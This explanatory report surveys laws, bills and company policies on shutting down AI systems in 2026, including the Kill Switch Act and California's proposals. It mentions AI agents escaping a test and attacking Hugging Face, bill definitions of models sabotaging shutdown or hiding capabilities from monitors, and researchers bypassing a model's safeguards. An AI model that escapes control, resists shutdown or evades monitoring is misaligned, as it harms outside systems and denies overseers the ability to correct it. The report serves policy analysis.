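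But the memoranda leave agencies a lot of leeway. Each agency decides which of its systems count as high-impact, and its chief AI officer can waive a safeguard in writing. In 2024 agencies could also ask for more time, and OMB granted extensions of up to a year for about 200 systems. The 2025 memorandum then gave agencies another year to comply, until April 2026. An agency could therefore have followed the rules while running a system without the required safeguards for two years after the original memorandum.

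### "Full shutdown" in California

In 2024, California's legislature tried to require private developers of the largest models to be able "to promptly enact a full shutdown". Senate Bill 1047 defined this as halting the training of a model, the model itself and every derivative that the developer controlled. The requirement would have covered a customised version on the developer's own servers but not a copy that somebody had downloaded, so developers could still have published open-weight models without promising to shut down copies they did not control.

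SB 1047 would mainly have required developers to be able to shut their models down, but it would also have required them to set out in advance the conditions for a shutdown and consider whether one could disrupt critical infrastructure. In some circumstances, operators of large computing clusters would have needed the same capability, which would have extended the rule to data centres that no law in force covers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in a risky setting.

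In 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a milder law, Senate Bill 53, which CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes as a compromise that requires transparency instead of regulatory control. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law does not require developers to be able to shut a model down, and it gives no official the power to order a shutdown.

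California's SB 53 requires developers to report incidents such as a model deceiving them to subvert their controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. California could therefore learn within a day that a model was evading control, but the law does not specify what the authority should do next. Perez adds that nothing ensures the authority would have the technical knowledge to intervene.

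The outcome in California fits a wider pattern. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares US state bills with foreign rules up to June 2026, found that the strictest bills failed, while modest ones that matched industry practice became law.

### The June 2026 directive

The most prominent government-induced halt of an AI model so far happened without any law written for the purpose. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies could use, except that classifiers (programs that sort requests) sent questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

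On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The company had 90 minutes to take Fable down, according to an Axios report that Perez cites.

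Anthropic said the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and could get it to identify security vulnerabilities and demonstrate how to exploit them. The government cited national security and acted under export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. It did not publish the directive or state its precise legal basis. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on frontier AI, but it offered only a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to new models and expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance.

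The government loosened the restrictions on Mythos on 26 June. Anthropic trained a classifier to block the bypass that the researchers had demonstrated, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day.

The government considered the bypass sufficient reason for the order. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". If other models could do the same things, removing this one would have given little protection. Outsiders cannot settle this question because the government never disclosed its evidence.

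The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act instead concluded that the government had used export law to shut down the two models because it had no better tool. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* corrects their account, since the order barred foreign nationals and Anthropic shut the models down entirely in response. This matters for designing a law because a company that can suspend one group of users can comply with a narrow order without cutting off everyone else. Anthropic's only quick way to comply was to cut off its American customers too.

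Perez considers the way the government restored access worth copying. It did so step by step, based on evidence that Anthropic had fixed the fault, and almost no existing law on stopping AI provides for this.

### Who could order what under the Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced their bill on 23 July 2026. According to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran introduce bill to require kill switch* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order developers to do so. Perez calls it the first American proposal to give a public authority power over a system in operation.

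The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices. It applies only to companies that offer such a system to others, for example through a hosted service, and earn at least $500 million a year from it. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from answering, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The ability to suspend particular users would have helped Anthropic in June only if it had also known which users were foreign.

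The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. She or he would have to act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. A covered incident means any of the following:

- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
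- it does something unintended that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- it hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The definition of loss of control is far wider than the Guidelines' standard that human control is "no longer possible". A shopping assistant that starts promoting products its operator did not choose would arguably qualify, even if an engineer could correct it in a minute. However, the order has to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, so the Secretary probably could not demand a full shutdown in such a case.

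The company would carry out the order itself. It would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied, which officials would then verify. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

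The bill does not specify when a model may return to service, and it gives customers who depend on the model no say. News reports have slightly overstated the bill's strength. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists slowing a model down among the abilities companies would have to maintain, but the bill only tells the Secretary to consider requiring it. Roll Call reports that CISA would decide which incidents count, but the bill lets CISA update only the definitions of the companies and technology covered.

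The two events that brought the bill publicity might both fall outside it. The June order responded to people bypassing a model's safeguards, and misuse by a person is not on the list unless the model also does something its developer did not intend. OpenAI's agents escaped during a test in July, and the definition excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Tom's Hardware and Anadolu Agency both conclude that the attack on Hugging Face would probably not have triggered the bill.

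The second conclusion is less certain. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so an attack on another company's servers does not qualify. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI's lawyers would surely cite that phrase. The text is dated 13 July, about a week before OpenAI disclosed that its agents were responsible, which probably explains why it does not address the case. Congress could remove the ambiguity by limiting the exclusion to conduct that stays inside the test environment.

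### Emergency buttons and other federal bills

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a simpler rule in his AI Emergency Button Act. Anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States would have to give it a kill switch, but the company would decide when to use it, so the bill would not force any developer to shut a model down.

On 16 September 2026 Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single objection can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that an open-ended mandate could cover AI throughout the economy and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead, but Kennedy refused because another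 study would mean more delay. The Senate never voted on the bill itself, so Anews' headline overstates what happened.

Paul's prescription example is a fair criticism of a bill that does not define its subject narrowly. It is a much weaker criticism of the Kill Switch Act, whose thresholds would exclude nearly all medical software, though not the general-purpose models that some of it runs on. ITPro reports that Representative Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, introduced an AI Emergency Button Act in the House on 24 September.

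Another proposal, the Frontier Act, goes further by covering AI development as well as use. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains that the bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July with four other sponsors. The secretary could act earlier than under the Kill Switch Act, which requires an incident to have already happened. The drawback is that the secretary would have to judge the risk of something that has not yet happened, probably with evidence that only the company holds.

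The bills made little progress that autumn. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that senators might not introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election. The same day, Trump and executives of six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on AI controls and audits, which does not mention stopping a system. None of the bills had become law by mid-November, and any that have not passed when the new Congress convenes in January 2027 will lapse.

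### California's November 2026 report

Newsom changed his mind about shutdown in September 2026, after AI agents escaped from tests and attacked outside systems. On 18 September he ordered state agencies to recommend ways to require a kill switch, a requirement that CalMatters notes was in the bill he vetoed two years earlier. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in mid-November. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote it with advice from the emergency services office and four outside experts, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House office that published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

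UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a report that proposes requiring large developers to prove they can shut their models down and letting the state order emergency shutdowns. To order a shutdown, state officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that humans will lose control. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and lift the order once the danger has passed. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court and ask a judge to suspend it in the meantime. After each order, the emergency services office would investigate and update its guidance.

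CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the shutdown power as one for cases where companies refuse to contain a system that has gone wrong. Under a law with that condition, companies would normally act first, and the state would step in only if they refused. The law would also need a deadline, because a company that keeps promising to fix the problem has not clearly refused.

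The recommendations avoid several faults of the other texts. The state could act on a serious risk of losing control, without waiting until control is "no longer possible", as under the termination obligation, or until an incident has occurred, as under the Kill Switch Act. The state would also have a duty to lift the order, which provides a rule on restarting that nearly every other text lacks. The report also proposes cutting the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, which would make early intervention more realistic.

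Officials could still lack the evidence they need to issue an order. During the attack on Hugging Face, they would not have known which company to send one to. The report proposes that state-licensed independent verifiers test models throughout development and give regulators their unedited findings. That would help officials judge a known model, but tracing unknown agents is a separate problem.

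The report's proposals would also let the state limit how far companies use AI to design its successors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). This limit would slow the development of new systems but would not stop one already in use.

The recommendations are not binding unless the legislature enacts them. California legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December 2026. Unless they act within weeks, Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, will decide whether to sign or veto any resulting bill.

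## What AI companies have accepted and opposed

Many laws on stopping AI systems let the company judge whether it has to stop, so the outcome often depends on the company's own rules. The large American developers have all published such rules and accept human control in general terms. It is less clear how much they have bound themselves to do, and several opposed the first serious attempt to put a shutdown requirement into American law.

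### Human control in company principles

Google published its first AI principles in June 2018, after employees protested against its work analysing drone footage for the Pentagon. It promised that its AI technologies would be subject to "appropriate human direction and control", and that its systems would offer opportunities for feedback, explanations and appeal. It did not say who would hear an appeal. It also listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

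In February 2025 Google replaced these principles with shorter ones, in which it promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms". The new version omits the appeal. It also omits the list of forbidden applications, which had given critics something definite to hold Google to. The change from "control" to "oversight" is similar to one the OECD had made nine months earlier. It probably matters less than the other two changes, because "appropriate" already let Google decide how much control was enough.

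Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, a rulebook for its own product teams, requires AI systems to include "capabilities that support informed human oversight and control". When Microsoft published the second version in June 2022, it also withdrew features of its facial analysis service that claimed to infer people's emotions or estimated traits such as age and gender. It explained that scientists don't agree on what counts as an emotion, and that inferences about emotion don't carry over reliably from one group of people to another. New customers lost access at once, and existing customers had a year. No court or regulator had ordered the withdrawal, and the termination obligation would not have applied because Microsoft had full control of the features throughout.

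None of these documents gives users a right to a human decision. The closest provisions are in the terms that AI companies impose on their business customers. Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* reports that, under changes Anthropic announced for November 2026, anyone who uses its Claude models for high-risk purposes in health, law or finance must have a person with the authority to review and change Claude's recommendations. A related standard for AI agents requires a qualified person to watch their autonomous actions and stop them if necessary. OpenAI and Google also forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions without human review or supervision.

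As written, these terms are stricter than Article 22 of the GDPR, because they have no exception for contracts or consent. But they are promises between two companies, so a patient whose insurer breaks them cannot enforce them, and will seldom know which model the insurer used. Anthropic could impose a severe penalty by cutting the insurer off, but only if it learned of the violation.

### The complaint about GPT-4

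The first notable attempt to use the Universal Guidelines against a large AI developer came in March 2023, when the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate OpenAI and halt further commercial releases of its GPT models. CAIDP, which puts promoting the Guidelines first among its goals in *About the Center for AI and Digital Policy*, alleged that GPT-4 was biased, deceptive and a risk to privacy and public safety, relying partly on risks that OpenAI had disclosed.

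The commission enforces a ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. It cannot enforce a principles document, so the Center cited the Guidelines and the OECD principles as evidence of the standards a responsible company should meet. The termination clause could have added little to the complaint, because nobody claimed that OpenAI had lost control of GPT-4. The clauses on bias, accuracy and evaluation before deployment fit the allegations much better.

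In July 2023, American newspapers reported that the commission had opened an investigation and sent OpenAI a long demand for records, covering false statements about people and the security of users' data. The complaint may have contributed to the investigation, but the commission did not say so. The commission did not suspend GPT-4, which stayed on the market until newer models replaced it.

The commission can stop the use of an AI system when it has the evidence. That December, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance after its system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. In that case, the commission could point to particular people whom staff had followed or searched. The Center was asking it to act against a general-purpose model mostly because of harm the model might cause.

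### The Seoul promise

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul organised by the British and South Korean governments, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish the level at which a severe risk from its models would become intolerable. They also promised that, "in the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level. Four more companies joined later.

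This promise applies much earlier than the termination obligation, since a company would have to hold back a model before anyone had lost control of it. It also makes no exception for what competitors do. But each company sets its own limits and judges whether it has met them, and no authority enforces those limits. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies, so it leaves out several signatories.

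Anthropic had made a similar promise before Seoul. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe its September 2023 safety policy as including a commitment to pause. The 2024 version kept a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, though its announcement emphasised new measures for transparency and accountability (Anthropic, 2026).

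In its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. The first is when it has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to match it. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, in which case it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

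Neither situation covers a close race against a careless rival, which is when a pause would set a company back most and possibly do the most good. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. It says that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. That may well be true, but every developer can say the same about the others, and if they all do, nobody stops. Anthropic seems to accept this, because it thinks the best solution is for third parties to govern all the frontier developers.

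Under the new policy, a model counts as highly capable if it crosses a threshold for automating AI research. One version of the threshold is a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to AI itself. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in its share prospectus on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, judging by what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain.

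Outsiders have trouble checking either statement. METR, which saw an unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report, calculated from the report's figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Anthropic has withheld some of the forecasts needed to judge future models.

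If the threshold is crossed, Anthropic plans to do ambitious security research, log all critical development work, systematically test its models' alignment and produce reports for outsiders to review, but the plan does not include stopping. Anthropic's first promise to delay would apply only if the company were clearly ahead, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the leading American companies as often only a few months apart.

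The prospectus also warns that some of Anthropic's processes may become "difficult for any individual or group of humans to understand and control". Companies list even unlikely risks in such filings, so this is not a forecast, but the situation it describes is close to the condition in the Guidelines' termination clause. In that situation, Anthropic plans to record everything and have AI search the records for problems.

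OpenAI has loosened its wording less. Its first framework, from December 2023, barred further development of a model whose risk was still critical after safeguards. Under the April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model of "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and at the "Critical" level it also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI would still have to stop if those safeguards were impossible, but it no longer says so directly. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI presented the revision as stronger because it defined more clearly what minimising a risk requires.

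Critics focused on another new sentence, quoted by Fortune (2025), under which OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI committed to announcing any such adjustment and to remaining more protective than the competitor.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. In August 2026 the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared a new framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). No law required the pause, which came a month after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, so embarrassment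 may have counted for as much as the framework. The episode shows that a company can pause training during a race without an agreement that its rivals will do the same.

Google DeepMind (2025), Google's AI laboratory, announced a procedure in February 2025 that makes public release depend on an internal decision. Its staff write a safety case, an argument that they have reduced severe risks to an acceptable level, and a corporate governance body must approve the case before general release. In a September update, Google DeepMind (2025) described "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". The company had also warned in February that Google's adherence might depend on whether other developers adopted similar protocols.

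The latest version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), appeared in April. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes it as an improvement overall but calls its new governance section thin, because the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. That criticism applies to all three companies, and it is the main reason to ask what legislation they would accept.

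### SB 1047 and what came after

California's SB 1047, the 2024 bill that would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown, divided the industry. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face criticised it as a threat to innovation and objected to "technically infeasible requirements". OpenAI argued that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and that regulating national security risks should be left to the federal government. Google also warned that California would become a bad place to develop AI. Meta, which published the weights of its models, objected that developers would be liable for what other people did with them.

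In June 2024 the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, responded to critics of the shutdown requirement by limiting it to copies of a model that the developer controls. The companies' remaining objections were mostly to liability and to a state regulating AI on its own.

Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, supported SB 1047, as did the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and more than a hundred current and former employees of the leading companies. Two former OpenAI employees wrote to Governor Newsom to criticise OpenAI's opposition to the bill. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most powerful models and be able to revoke those licences. SB 1047 would have given California considerably less power than that. OpenAI could fairly answer that Altman had asked for a federal agency, but Congress had not created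 one.

Anthropic asked for changes, mainly so that the state could not penalise a company before any harm had occurred. After Wiener made most of them, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he did not quite endorse it.

By 2026 Anthropic supported more regulation than it had in 2024. Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that frontier models should have to pass technical tests, as aircraft do, and that the authorities should block or reverse the release of any that fail. The proposal limits this power to four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. The rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. Fines would rise with repeated violations.

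Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported the proposal on 10 June. Two days later the Commerce Department issued the order that led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic stood by the proposal but objected that the order had not gone through a proper statutory process, and that the same standard, applied to everyone, would essentially halt all new releases. Supporting a government power to block dangerous models is consistent with objecting to a particular order.

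A leaked draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress is harder to reconcile with the June proposal. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi relays criticism from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode that the draft would override significant parts of state law, apparently including states' power to block dangerous deployments, and would make it extremely hard for federal officials to block a system. In June, Anthropic opposed overriding state law unless the federal law was at least as strong as its own framework. Amodei's long reply to Calvin listed choices that had cost the company money, such as delaying its Mythos model. Zvi, who is often critical of Anthropic, accepts that those costs were real but doubts that the draft would be clearly better than no law.

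### Slowing down without stopping

Perez notes that in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers called for an international capacity to deliberately slow automated AI development. Amodei signed the call and published his own plan on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing the growth of capabilities. AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and he feared that in six to twelve months a swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over much of the internet.

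The plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic committed to do immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei stresses that pacing does not mean halting training. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He believes an extra year or two now could greatly reduce those dangers.

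Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman agreed and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply endorsed the whole plan. The head of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

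Satya Nadella of Microsoft said that superintelligence is not worth pursuing unless it helps humanity and stays under human control. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, said a slowdown would not happen (Business Today, *Machine vs. man*). President Trump also disagreed with the call for a slowdown (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race makes the risks worse but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. A leader gains if everyone agrees to keep their current places, but it also has the most to lose by slowing alone. In November, Anthropic slowed alone to a modest extent. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company postponed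 the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work.

Amodei announced the delay in a second essay on 30 November and called voluntary commitments insufficient. He now goes further than his June proposal and wants regulators to be able to block internal training and use as well as public releases. He still regards stopping AI development as infeasible and undesirable. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". This is his firmest promise to stop, but it depends entirely on what the company believes, and he doesn't say what evidence would lead it to that belief.

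### Who should hold authority

The last dispute of the year was over whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than any human. On 25 November Axios reported that some Anthropic employees close to Amodei believed humans will and should safely hand over authority instead of fighting to keep it. An Anthropic spokesperson disputed the portrayal, saying that Amodei had consistently championed human supervision and that the company trains Claude to preserve human control, according to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*.

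Rivals had already spoken against giving up control to AI, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said that curing cancer in exchange for losing "all agency and control and voice in the future" was "a terrible sales pitch" (The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*).

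In a reply quoted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have promised faster and better decisions than democracy for thousands of years, and that even if they were right, nobody should give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. He said this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". He also complained that people confuse AI running the world with AI doing particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

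His critics could cite earlier remarks that his reply did not address. In February he had told the *New York Times* that he favoured handing "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI, and in late 2024 he had predicted that AI systems would be "the leaders". The prediction need not express a wish. The February remark is compatible with his reply if he was thinking of cars or surgery, where the only question is whether a human or an AI makes fewer mistakes. It is harder to reconcile with UNESCO's recommendation that people should not, as a rule, cede life-and-death decisions to AI.

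Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks leaves out most of the decisions that the right to human determination was meant to cover. Refusing asylum or stopping a disabled person's care is both a specific task that software can do and a small act of governing. Neither Amodei nor his rivals said who should make such decisions. Amodei did accuse some rival chief executives, whom he did not name, of repeating that AI should be "just a tool" without making their products any different.

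He conceded that society may want limits on AI that builds its own successors, and that Anthropic did not expect it to be safe for Claude to do this fully autonomously. Claude was already writing over 90% of Anthropic's code. In his essay a few days later, he proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable new model may help improve future models. Anthropic will start with a 14-day wait.
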